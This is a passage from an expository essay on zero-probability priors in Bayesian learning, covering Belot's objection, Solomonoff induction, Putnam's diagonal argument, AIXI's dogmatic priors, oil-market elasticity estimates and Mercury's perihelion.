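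Non-Bayesian methods do no better on the question about rational numbers, as Belot acknowledges. He objects instead to Bayesians' confidence, which he calls "orgulity", an old word for pride. A sensible person might choose a method and still think it could fail, but Doob's theorem implies that Bayesians must give probability zero to the set of all sequences on which their own method would fail.

Several replies question the sense of "typical", which comes from topology. Nielsen doubts that this branch of mathematics has any bearing on reasonable belief. Gong and colleagues cite a result that supports this doubt. In a sequence that is typical by Belot's standard, the proportion of 1s keeps swinging all the way between 0 and 1 for ever, which nobody expects of a coin. A weaker form of the charge still holds, because every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, including at least one for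 each possible opening string of digits, and must give them a total probability of exactly zero.

Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that we should read the theorem as a statement about long but finite sequences. After any finite number of digits, an observer may expect to be close to the truth and still give a positive probability to being badly wrong. The certainty applies only in the limit, which nobody reaches. This reading removes much of the arrogance but also weakens the reassurance Bayesians wanted from the theorem. Also in 2015, Brian Weatherson accepted Belot's objection to single priors and took it as a reason to represent a person's opinion by a set of priors.

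Adam Elga's 2016 reply rejects an assumption of Doob's theorem called countable additivity. Under this assumption, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. This rules out a fair lottery over all whole numbers, in which each ticket has probability zero but some ticket is certain to win. The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought such a lottery coherent. Without the assumption, a Bayesian can assign a positive probability to never reaching the truth, and Elga gives an example in which that probability is 1.

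Gong and colleagues object that this modesty can be empty. In Elga's example, the observer almost surely ends up certain of a falsehood. Even an observer who admitted that risk at the start will act on the final certainty as if there had been no risk, because a credence of 1 leads to the same decisions however it came about. Their objection is convincing for cases of this kind, because a doubt that never affects later credences does not protect against error.

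### Choosing priors by the posteriors they lead to

Lin (2025), in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?*, treats convergence as a requirement on priors instead of a consequence of them. Lin argues that people should first ask what they ought to believe after various kinds of evidence, then use conditionalization to work out which priors would lead to those beliefs.

The simplest such requirement, which the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970, is that every hypothesis under serious consideration must be able to reach a credence above 1/2 on some possible evidence. If the question is whether all swans are white, this excludes the even spread, under which the credence in the law stays at zero. It also excludes a sufficiently small infinitesimal prior, which regularity would allow. But it does not require a positive prior for every exact proportion of white swans, as regularity impossibly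 does. Lin adds that the credence in a true law should approach 1 as favourable cases accumulate.

An old objection to judging priors by their long-run behaviour is that we will all be dead in the long run. Lin answers that a judgement about enormous samples is a thought experiment, and philosophers do not dismiss thought experiments for being unrealistic. Conditionalization links beliefs after an enormous sample to beliefs after a small one, so a requirement on the former also restricts what a person may believe now. Where no prior can succeed on every sequence, as with Belot's question, Lin asks only for the highest standard of convergence that the problem allows.

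Lin's most ambitious example comes from a 1998 paper by Diaconis and Freedman about fitting an unknown curve to noisy points. The observer's prior covers a series of models, in which model k divides the range into 2ᵏ equal pieces and gives the curve a constant height on each. If the prior is countably additive and rules out no region within any model, the models' weights must fall faster than 1/2ᵏ, and even faster than 1/k!, for belief to concentrate around the true curve, whatever it is. Lin takes this as a justification of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. A prior can fail here because its weights fall too slowly, whereas Freedman's earlier prior failed because its weights fell too fast.

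The justification is weaker than it looks, because the requirement restricts only the weights of models late in the series. Someone could give almost no weight to the first hundred models and nearly all of the weight to the next one, and still converge, as long as the later weights fell fast enough. In the swan case, too, a prior of one in a million on the law satisfies Lin's requirement just as a prior of 1/2 does, although someone who starts from the lower prior must see far more white swans to reach the same credence.

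## A learner that rules out no computable world

Lin asks only that a prior be able to reach the true answer to the question at hand. A more ambitious aim is a single prior for every question, with no harmful zeros. No prior can give a positive probability to every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, because there are too many to fit on even an infinite list. But a computer program is a finite string of symbols, so all programs can be listed and each given a positive probability.

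### Weights from random programs

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based such a prior on the lengths of programs. Suppose we code our observations as 0s and 1s, with 1 for a white swan and 0 for any other. We then choose a universal machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. It reads its program one bit at a time and prints digits that it cannot later change. If tosses of a fair coin supply the program, the prior probability of a string x is the probability that the output begins with x:

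M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p).

The sum includes every program p that makes the machine print x, counting each program's bits only up to the one that completes x. A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million, the probability Lindley suggested for the moon being made of green cheese, and a 100-bit program has a weight of about 10⁻³⁰.

A program that prints 1 forever is very short, so "all swans are white" starts with a probability well above zero, whereas a uniform prior over the proportion of white swans gives it a probability of zero. The prior also covers chance processes, because a program can use the later coin tosses as a source of randomness. Solomonoff's paper contained few rigorous results, and Leonid Levin made the idea mathematically rigorous around 1970. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's approach solves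 the problem of formalizing induction.

Their case rests on a guarantee that the forecasts almost surely approach the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. This follows from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, because the prior gives every such process a positive weight. If a 20-bit program prints a deterministic sequence, the log₂(1/w) limit on a Bayesian's extra loss means that the learner loses at most 20 bits in total. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence continues.

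The guarantee does not cover processes that no program can simulate. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish as saying that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians". Yet the learner can predict some of these processes well. For example, a coin's probability of heads might be a number whose digits no program can generate. Laplace's rule is a short program that still forecasts this coin well, and Solomonoff's learner loses only a fixed number of bits more than Laplace's rule, so it will forecast the coin well too. The better defence of the prior is therefore that it competes with every computable method of prediction, whether or not the world is computable.

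### How much the machine matters

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so the prior's weights depend on the choice of machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that some versions of the prior will therefore predict a one after ten zeros.

The disagreement is limited because any universal machine can run another's programs with a translator. If the first machine needs a translator c bits long to run the second's programs, no string's probability on the second machine can be more than 2ᶜ times its probability on the first. Translation works in both directions, so neither machine assigns zero probability to anything that has positive probability on the other. Under each version of the prior, their forecasts will therefore almost certainly merge.

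A 100-bit translator, however, allows the priors of two machines to differ by a factor of about 10³⁰, so the bound does not help someone predict the next digit after seeing ten zeros. The choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, but the theory gives no figure for how much data is enough.

### Why no program can calculate it

To calculate M(x), we would need to know which programs print x. We could run all programs side by side and add each one's weight when it printed x, so that the running total would rise towards M(x). But some programs run for a very long time without printing anything, and no general procedure can tell which of them will eventually print more, so we would never know how much of the total was still missing.

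Forecasts are even harder to compute. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), and this ratio can move up or down as both totals grow. (Because some programs stall, the probabilities of 0 and 1 also add up to less than 1, but we can rescale them.) To get a forecast, we have to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the result is an ordinary computable method, which lacks the guarantee.

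### Putnam's diagonal argument

The guarantee disappears because of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic. Putnam thought an adequate method should eventually detect any computable pattern, and should itself be computable. He proved that no method can do both. In its simplest form, the proof constructs a sequence that defeats any given method:

1. Take any program that reads the digits so far and gives a probability that the next digit is 1.
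2. Run it before the first digit. If it gives 1 a probability below 1/2, write 1. Otherwise write 0.
3. Run it again on the digits written so far, and choose the next digit by the same rule.
4. Continue for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable, because a program can run the method and write down whichever digit the method assigns the lower probability. (If the method's probabilities can only be calculated approximately, close approximations are enough.) But the method never gives the next digit a probability above 1/2. It therefore gives the first n digits a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, and the whole sequence a probability of zero.

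Laplace's rule shows how ordinary such a sequence can be.

| Digits so far | Laplace's probability of 1 | Digit we write |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The digits alternate between 0 and 1. A child would soon see the pattern, but Laplace's rule only counts 0s and 1s, so its forecasts stay close to 1/2 forever. The prior of zero on this sequence is harmful, unlike the zero that a uniform prior puts on each exact heads-rate of a coin.

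We can fix this fault by giving half the prior to the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and the other half to Laplace's rule. The new method learns the alternating sequence quickly, but steps 1 to 4 now produce 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The first digit rules out the alternating sequence, which starts with 0, and after that the method relies only on Laplace's rule. We could add this new sequence to the prior, and then the next one, but each revised method would fail on another sequence. Belot proves that even if both the learner and the sequence must be computable, the sequences on which a method fails are, in a topological sense, far more common than those on which it succeeds.

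Solomonoff's prior detects every computable sequence, so Putnam's argument is also a proof that no program can calculate its forecasts.

### Replies to Putnam

Carnap replied that some patterns are not worth detecting. Putnam's example was a sequence in which the prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap doubted that any physicist would take such a law seriously. He wanted to consider only laws in which each case depends on a fixed number of cases just before it. That is a reasonable inductive bias, but by adopting it Carnap conceded that his method cannot detect some patterns.

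Putnam preferred a method that accepts the first listed hypothesis that fits all the data so far, and lets scientists add new hypotheses to the list. It will settle on any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, argues that comparing this method with Bayesian learning is unfair to Bayesians. If a program generates the list, the diagonal argument applies to Putnam's method too. If the proposals come from outside the method, a Bayesian should also be allowed to receive them.

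In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff replied that incomputability does not prevent people from using his prior for practical prediction. They can limit how long each program runs, and raise the limit as computers improve. Neth thinks this reply undermines the earlier one about the choice of machine. One computable approximation may give a positive probability to a sequence to which another gives zero. Blackwell and Dubins's condition then fails, and by Nielsen and Stewart's theorem, at least one of the two priors gives a positive probability to complete polarization.

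Neth is right that a supporter cannot use both replies together. An approximation may still predict well, but not because of the guarantee. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's prior for some choice of machine and time limit, so the advice to approximate it rules out almost nothing.

Blind spots of this kind matter when a learner faces an opponent, who, unlike nature, has a reason to run the learner's forecasting program and do the opposite. One example is a game where one player tries to guess whether the other will show heads or tails. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that have to predict each other. The theory guarantees accurate predictions only if each agent's prior gives some weight to the world it actually inhabits, which includes other agents who are predicting it.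 They meet this condition by widening the set of hypotheses with a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

An agent that acts as well as observes faces a further difficulty, because its beliefs influence which evidence it receives. Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) is an idealized agent of this kind. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It gives every computable environment a positive prior, updates by conditionalization, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, counting later rewards for less. AIXI is even further from computable than Solomonoff's forecasts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that no program can reliably converge on AIXI's choices, even with unlimited time. A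 program can, however, converge on the choices of a version whose expected reward is within any chosen margin of the best.

A second paper by Leike and Hutter, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), concerns a problem that unlimited computing power would not solve. It constructs a prior that they call dogmatic. This prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, although "dogmatic" usually describes a prior that gives zero to something possible. Theirs is dogmatic about a policy, a rule that selects an action after every possible history.

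Their theorem starts from any computable policy π, any prior ξ that gives every computable environment a positive weight, and any ε above zero. It states that there is another such prior, ξ′, under which the action that π selects is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and the expected future reward from continuing with π, calculated with ξ on a scale from 0 to 1, is greater than ε.

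The proof adds one environment to the mixture. This environment behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but after any departure it never gives any reward again, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2. If ε is 0.01, the added environment has 100 times the weight of the original mixture, so their shares are about 0.990 and 0.0099. An agent that departs from π expects no reward from the added environment and at most 1 from the original mixture, so it expects at most 0.0099 overall. If it follows π, it expects the same reward as under ξ, which is more than 0.01.

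While the agent follows π, it also gets no evidence about the threat, because the threatening environment and the original mixture give every observation the same probability. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so the agent's credence in hell remains at 0.990.

This change of prior would do little damage to a learner that only makes forecasts, because the original mixture keeps a weight of 0.005 and the extra loss is therefore at most log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. An agent that chooses actions can lose almost all the reward it could have earned. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third digit right, its average reward of 1/3 is still far above ε, so the agent keeps following π and does worse than random guessing.

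Leike and Hutter consider the machines behind such priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a natural machine to have a short translator to and from some reference machine, but we would then have to choose the reference machine. A simpler example shows that an agent can fall into the same trap with much more moderate beliefs than this prior, which presumably nobody would choose on purpose.

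### One trial, reversible or not

An agent chooses between two options in every round. The known option always gives a reward of 0.5. With probability p, the unknown option gives a reward of 1 in every round, and otherwise it always gives 0. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward n rounds from now counts 0.99ⁿ times as much as one now. The known option is therefore worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50 in total, and an option that always gives 1 is worth 100.

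If the agent can return to the known option after a bad trial, failure costs it only one round's pay. A bad trial brings 0 now and 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 from the next round onwards. Trying is better than staying if

100p + 49.5(1 − p) > 50,

which is true when p is above 0.5/50.5, or about 0.01. If a bad trial is irreversible, and the agent receives nothing ever again, trying is better only if 100p > 50, so p must be above 0.5.

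| Discount factor | p needed if a bad trial is reversible | p needed if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.5 |

As an agent becomes more patient, it will test less and less probable hypotheses, but only if it can recover from a bad result. If it cannot recover, patience makes no difference, because the loss lasts as long as the gain.

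Suppose p is 0.4 and a bad trial is irreversible. The agent expects a total reward of 40 from a trial and 50 from staying with the known option, so it always stays, and its credence that the unknown option is better remains 0.4. If the unknown option would have yielded 1, the agent forgoes half the reward it could have had, but it has not reasoned badly.

The agent with p = 0.4 would try the unknown option if the known one gave a reward below 0.4, because it would then risk losing less. This threshold, p, corresponds to ε in Leike and Hutter's theorem. The dogmatic prior can make ε as small as we like, so the agent keeps to its policy even when it expects very little reward from it.

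### Unrevised but revisable

This agent can behave just like one that gives the better option a prior of zero, since both take the known option in every round. But they respond differently to evidence that arrives another way. Suppose both watch somebody else try the unknown option and receive 1. The first agent's credence rises from 0.4 to 1, while the second cannot conditionalize, because it gave probability zero to what it has just seen. Similarly, someone who thinks a wild mushroom is probably poisonous will not eat it to find out, but can still learn from a botanist.

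The remedies also differ, since a prior of zero requires changing the prior, while a belief the agent never tests requires changing how the agent acts. Leike and Hutter suggest adding some exploration for its own sake. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis with probability equal to its current credence in that hypothesis, then acts for a while as if it were true. In the reversible game with p = 0.005, an ordinary Bayesian would never try the unknown option, but an agent that drew a new hypothesis every round would try it after about 200 rounds on average, and one trial would settle the question.

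*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike's 2016 thesis, proves that the value of Thompson sampling approaches the value of the best policy available from the agent's current position. After an irreversible bad trial, every policy earns nothing, so the agent still matches the best one. The thesis therefore guarantees low total losses only in environments where agents can recover from their mistakes.

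In the irreversible game with p = 0.4, an agent that drew a new hypothesis every round would almost certainly try the unknown option within about ten rounds. It would then have a 60% chance of losing everything. Under its own prior, its expected total is about 40, compared with 50 if it never explores.

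## The oil market: an exact zero in published economics

An agent can sometimes settle a question by trying the unknown option, but economists cannot raise the world price of oil to see how much more producers would pump. They have to learn from the prices and quantities the market has produced. They disagree about whether oil prices move mainly because of supply, as when a war shuts down wells, or because of demand, as when a boom makes buyers want more. The two may affect the economy differently. In *Structural Interpretation of Vector Autoregressions with Incomplete Identification* (2017, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019), Baumeister and Hamilton estimated that a loss of supply that raises the price by 10% lowers world economic activity by 0.5% after a year. They found no such effect when stronger demand for oil raises the price.

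Much of the disagreement comes down to one number, which an influential earlier paper had set to exactly zero.

### Two curves and one set of data

The number is the short-run price elasticity of supply, the percentage by which producers raise their output within a month when the price rises by 1%. If it is 0.1, a 10% price rise brings 1% more oil. The short-run price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the amount buyers want within a month when the price rises by 1%, and it is normally negative.

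Let q be a month's unexpected percentage change in output and p the unexpected percentage change in price. In the simplest model,

supply: q = αp + s,

demand: q = βp + d,

where α and β are the two elasticities, and s and d are unrelated shocks to supply and demand. Each month's output and price must satisfy both equations at once, so a plot of the monthly figures shows neither curve by itself.

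If the shocks follow the bell curve, the records contain only three useful facts: the variance of q, the variance of p and the covariance between them. The model has four unknowns, which are α, β and the variances of s and d. More months of data measure the three facts more precisely but never supply a fourth. Someone has to bring in an outside assumption, such as a value for α. Because s and d are uncorrelated, that value then determines the other elasticity:

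β = [V(q) − αC] / [C − αV(p)],

where V stands for variance and C for the covariance.

We can try this with figures for 1959 to 2019 from Baumeister and Hamilton (2021), in *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*. The unexpected monthly changes had a standard deviation of 1.43% for output and 6.97% for the price, and the correlation between them was only about −0.03. (Their own model also includes economic activity, which this simplified version leaves out.)

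| Supply elasticity we assume | Demand elasticity that follows | Share of unexpected price variation due to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.0258 | −1.3 | 2% |
| 0.05 | −0.8 | 7% |
| 0.10 | −0.4 | 21% |
| 0.15 | −0.3 | 37% |

All five rows fit the data equally well, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. Two Bayesians who disagree only about which row is right will therefore still disagree, however many months of data they see. But the answer to the original question depends heavily on the row, since supply is responsible for almost none of the price variation in the first and over a third in the last.

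### Zero, or at most 0.0258

In 2009 the economist Lutz Kilian chose the first row. He assumed that oil producers do not respond to the price within the same month, which makes α exactly zero. Economists call this an identifying assumption because it lets them calculate the remaining unknowns.

Three years later Kilian and Daniel Murphy allowed any value from 0 to 0.0258. They took the upper limit from August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The price rose by 45.3% that month, output outside Iraq and Kuwait rose by 1.17%, and 1.17/45.3 is 0.0258. They thought the response in a normal month would be smaller, because in 1990 producers had spare capacity and agreed that they needed to calm the market.

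Baumeister and Hamilton showed that both papers' assumptions can be written as priors, though neither paper presented them that way. Kilian's prior puts all the probability on α = 0. Kilian and Murphy's spreads it evenly from 0 to 0.0258 and gives every higher value a probability of zero. For the other unknowns, such as the demand elasticity, the matching priors are almost flat. When Baumeister and Hamilton ran a Bayesian analysis with the first set of priors, they got the same estimates as Kilian's original method. With the second set, they matched Kilian and Murphy's estimates almost exactly. Kilian (2021), in *Facts and Fiction in Oil Market Modeling*, objects that their version of the Kilian and Murphy model only resembles the original and contains extra restrictions.

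An elasticity of zero is different from a probability of zero. A zero elasticity means that producers pump the same amount this month whatever happens to the price, which may be close to the truth. A researcher could give that value a prior of 0.9, spread the remaining 0.1 over other values, and still learn from the data. Kilian's assumption gave it a prior of 1, which left a probability of zero for every other elasticity, including those very near zero. Fixing the elasticity at 0.15 would also have ruled out every other value. Baumeister and Hamilton call such assumptions "dogmatic priors", using the term in its usual sense rather than Leike and Hutter's.

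### How a fixed supply curve distorts demand

A learner who wrongly rules out a coin's true heads-rate becomes certain of the nearest permitted rate, and a count of heads can then reveal the mistake. In the oil model, the fit can't reveal a wrong α, because β and the variances of the shocks adjust until the model fits the data as well as it would with the right one, so the estimated demand curve is wrong too.

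If producers respond a little to the price, growth in demand raises both price and output, while a supply failure raises the price and lowers output. The two effects can cancel, which would explain why the overall correlation is close to zero. Fixing α at zero rules out this explanation, because only supply shocks can then change output within the month. The weak correlation then has to mean that changes in supply hardly move the price, which happens only if buyers react enormously to small price changes. With α at zero, the formula becomes β = V(q)/C. A covariance just below zero makes β a huge negative number, and one just above zero makes it positive, which would mean that buyers want more oil when it costs more.

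When Baumeister and Hamilton included economic activity and fixed α at zero, they got a demand elasticity of −5.96. A 10% price rise would then cut oil consumption by about 60% within the month. Price rises of that size are common, but nobody has observed such a fall in consumption. Baumeister and Hamilton cite a review of 296 estimates for gasoline, in which the average short-run elasticity was −0.26, and they expect crude oil to have a smaller one.

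They then relaxed the assumption slightly by spreading the prior for α evenly from 0 to 0.025, and left the prior for demand almost flat.

| | α fixed at 0 | α between 0 and 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that demand slopes upward | 17.5% | 2.9% |
| Probability that a 10% price rise changes demand by more than 20% | 97% | 56% |

The seemingly tiny change in the supply prior makes the demand estimates much less strange. They are still implausible, and Baumeister and Hamilton concluded that the limit on supply was too tight.

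Kilian rejects the inference from these demand figures. Oil can be stored, so production in a given month need not equal consumption. The 2009 and 2012 models leave out inventories, and he argues that one cannot infer a demand elasticity from them. In a 2019 reply subtitled *Setting the Record Straight*, Baumeister and Hamilton answer that the figure then describes total demand, for storage as well as for use. On that reading the figure is still a demand elasticity, but it is somewhat less absurd, because demand for storage could be more sensitive to price than demand for fuel.

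In 2014 Kilian and Murphy published a model that includes inventories but keeps the limit of 0.0258 on the supply elasticity. It also limits the demand elasticity, so Kilian is right that his side did not ignore what people knew about demand. The model's program generates random sets of parameter values and discards those that break any of its rules. When Baumeister and Hamilton ran it, 25,887 of five million sets passed every test except the limit on supply, and only 16 of those also met that limit. Kilian replies that informative restrictions should produce a high rejection rate, and that later studies with thousands of accepted sets reached the same conclusions. He is right that the count alone does not make the limit false, but it does mean that the limit determined the low supply elasticity more than the data or the other rules did.

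### Allowing larger values

Baumeister and Hamilton built their own model, which includes inventories and uses spread-out priors for both elasticities. Their prior for the supply elasticity peaks at 0.1, gives about a 10% probability to values above 0.5, and is above zero for every positive value. The prior for the demand elasticity is its mirror image. After combining these priors with the data, they estimated a supply elasticity of about 0.15 and a demand elasticity of about −0.35.

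Supply shocks are also more important in this model. They account for 46% of the price rise in the months around the invasion of Kuwait and 47% of the rise from January 2007 to June 2008. In the 2009 and 2012 models, supply disruptions played little direct part in the 1990 price rise.

Baumeister and Hamilton used a second prior to test whether the estimate was near 0.1 only because the original prior peaked there. The second prior spread 80% of its weight evenly between 0 and 0.0258 and used the original prior for the other 20%. The estimate was again 0.15, and the shares of the price movements hardly changed. As with Lindley's moon of green cheese, evidence could support larger values as long as their prior probability was above zero.

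The result depends on the prior for demand, however. The data tie the two elasticities together, so prior knowledge about demand counts against a very small supply elasticity. In the simplified model, a supply elasticity of 0.0258 or less requires a demand elasticity of −1.3 or more negative, and Baumeister and Hamilton's prior gives that region a probability of only about 0.7%. When they made both elasticity priors much weaker, the estimated supply elasticity fell and estimated demand became more elastic.

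Baumeister and Hamilton removed the zero that they thought did the most damage, but their model still breaks Cromwell's rule in places. Its prior gives a negative supply elasticity a probability of zero, although a government that needs a fixed income from oil could conceivably pump less when the price rises. Several other coefficients are set to exactly zero. For example, economic activity can affect output within the month only through the price.

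### The case for a response near zero

Kilian's strongest argument is that the flow from a drilled well depends mostly on geology, and that producers can announce an increase much faster than they can deliver one. He considers an elasticity of 0.15 unrealistic because it means that world output rises by 1.5% within the month if demand pushes the price up by 10%. Zhou (2019) relaxed the old limit to 0.04 in *Refining the Workhorse Oil Market Model*, and Kilian defends that figure as the highest value that credible studies support.

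Other evidence points to a larger response. Baumeister and Hamilton note that the United Arab Emirates cut output by 19.5% in August 1990, after Iraq had threatened countries that produced too much. Leaving the Emirates out of the 1990 calculation raises the result from 0.0258 to 0.043. Kilian replies that the Emirates decided on the cut before the threat, and that Iraq could not have invaded them without first conquering Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia has also changed its output quickly several times. Dario Caldara, Michele Cavallo and Matteo Iacoviello studied how other producers responded to strikes, hurricanes and wars, and estimated an elasticity of 0.081, with a standard error of 0.037. Kilian disputes their statistical method.

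Baumeister and Hamilton consider 0.081 the best direct estimate for the world as a whole, about half their own estimate of 0.15. The evidence on producers therefore suggests that the elasticity is small. It does not justify certainty that the elasticity is below 0.0258, or even below 0.04, because two standard errors above 0.081 is 0.155.

These numbers are hard to compare because the two sides define the elasticity differently. Baumeister and Hamilton define it as the response of output to the price when economic activity and inventories stay fixed. Kilian and Murphy let both change, and Kilian argues that most outside estimates do the same. A limit taken from such estimates may not apply exactly to Baumeister and Hamilton's elasticity.

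### Ad hoc priors and miscounted consumption

In a comment on the 2017 working paper, Kilian and Zhou objected that Baumeister and Hamilton had to rely on "ad hoc prior specifications". The objection has some merit, since nothing in economics requires a peak at 0.1 or the particular bell-like curve they chose. Kilian adds that Baumeister and Hamilton's priors together imply that a worldwide boom lowers the price of oil, which nobody believes and they did not intend. This is a useful criticism of any model with many unknowns, because priors that look reasonable individually can combine into an unreasonable one.

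He goes too far when he complains that they consider elasticities of 0.9, or even infinity, plausible in advance. Their prior assigns a probability of about 2% to values above 0.9 and zero probability to an infinite elasticity. A limit of 0.0258 is also an ad hoc choice, and data can correct a poorly chosen curve more easily than a poorly chosen limit.

The two sides agree that the presence of an upper limit matters more than the shape of the prior below it. Kilian takes the test with the second prior as evidence for this. He also cites Ana Maria Herrera and Sandeep Rangaraju, who imposed a tight limit on Baumeister and Hamilton's model and found a small role for supply shocks, much as earlier studies had. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where the prior should be zero.

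Kilian also found a mistake in how Baumeister and Hamilton calculated the growth of oil consumption. Consumption is output minus what goes into storage. Suppose the world produces 100 units every month and stores one. Consumption is 99 units each month and does not grow. Baumeister and Hamilton subtracted the month's addition to storage from the growth in output. In this example, that is 0% minus 1%, so consumption would appear to fall by 1%. They should have subtracted the *change* in the amount going into storage, which here is zero.

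They defended the formula as a good approximation because additions to storage are small on average compared with output. But monthly changes in output are small too, and Kilian calculates that the formula overstates consumption growth by up to 3.3 percentage points in some months and understates it by up to 4.2 in others. He is right about the error, but we cannot tell from this how much correcting it would change the estimates.

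### Data to 2024

Michał Rubaszek and Karol Szafranek, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, measured the effect in *Modeling oil consumption in Baumeister and Hamilton's (2019) model*, a set of slides for a December 2025 workshop. They corrected the consumption formula and kept the original priors. They ran the original and corrected versions on data to the end of 2016, as in the original study, and then on data to June 2024.

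| Data to | Version | Supply elasticity | 90% interval | Supply's share of price variation, one month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Original | 0.145 | 0.072 to 0.303 | 27% |
| December 2016 | Corrected | 0.132 | 0.064 to 0.303 | 23% |
| June 2024 | Original | 0.071 | 0.032 to 0.126 | 14% |
| June 2024 | Corrected | 0.065 | 0.029 to 0.119 | 12% |

The correction lowers the elasticity by less than a tenth in either period, while adding seven and a half years of data roughly halves it. Rubaszek and Szafranek conclude that demand is the main driver of the oil price, as Kilian and Murphy did. But the shares are uncertain. In the last row, the 90% interval for supply's share runs from 5% to 27%.

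The original model's new estimate, 0.071, is just below its 90% interval from the older data. This could be chance, or producers may have become less responsive. The model cannot be used to distinguish these explanations, because it assumes a constant elasticity for the whole period and so gives any change over time a probability of zero.

Kilian and Murphy's restrictive bias may have been close to the truth. The latest corrected estimate, 0.065, is nearer to their limit of 0.0258 than to Baumeister and Hamilton's 0.15. Anyone who relied on the old limit in 2019 would have been roughly right that supply shocks play a modest part. But the limit is just below the new 90% interval, so the corrected model assigns less than a 5% probability to the entire range Kilian and Murphy allowed.

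The estimate could fall from 0.145 to 0.071 only because the prior allowed both values. An elasticity fixed at zero would have stayed at zero, and the new figures could have changed only the other parts of the model.

A researcher who expects a response near zero can express that view without a hard limit. Kilian mentions an exponential prior that he and Zhou suggested in 2019, which is highest at zero, falls steadily and stops at an upper limit. Without that limit, the prior could still put nearly all its weight on tiny elasticities, but evidence of a larger response could change the estimate.

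## Mercury's orbit: a true theory that nobody had listed

Kilian and Murphy knew what a supply elasticity of 0.15 would mean and deliberately ruled it out. Astronomers, by contrast, spent over fifty years trying to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit without considering general relativity, the right explanation, because nobody had thought of it before 1915.

### Forty-three arcseconds

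Mercury travels round the Sun in an ellipse, and the point nearest the Sun, the perihelion, moves slowly forward. Seen from the Earth, it advances by about 5,600 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, attribute about 5,026 of these to the slow change in the direction of the Earth's axis and about 531 to the pull of the other planets. Newton's theory does not explain the remaining 42.56 ± 0.94 arcseconds.

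The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier discovered the excess in 1859 and put it at 38 arcseconds. He suspected an unseen planet, with good reason. Thirteen years earlier he had used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to work out where an unknown planet must be, and Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. In December 1859, as *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) recounts, the amateur astronomer Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a body cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier named the planet Vulcan and searched for it in vain. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that a planet able to explain the excess would need 1.6 times the mass of Mercury and would have been visible since antiquity.

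Other proposals also failed. According to *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis*, a ring of dust or asteroids would have disturbed the orbits of Mercury and Venus in ways that conflict with observation. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the excess would follow if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but that exponent gave wrong results for the other planets.

On 18 November 1915 Albert Einstein presented a calculation based on general relativity, his new theory of gravity. The theory adds an advance of

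6πGM / (c²p)

radians per orbit, where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light and p is a length that depends on the size and shape of the orbit. For Mercury this comes to 43 arcseconds a century, and the formula contains no number that anyone could adjust to fit. The gap Einstein had to close was then 45 arcseconds, give or take 5, according to Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*.

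### A theory with no prior at all

An example with invented probabilities shows how omitting the true theory affects an astronomer's credences. Suppose that in 1900 the astronomer considers only two explanations, unseen matter near the Sun, with a prior of 2/3, and an altered law of gravity, with a prior of 1/3. Either could have produced almost any excess, so suppose that one between 41 and 45 arcseconds has a probability of only 0.02 under the first and 0.01 under the second. Observing such an excess raises the odds on unseen matter from 2:1 to 4:1, and the credences become 0.8 and 0.2.

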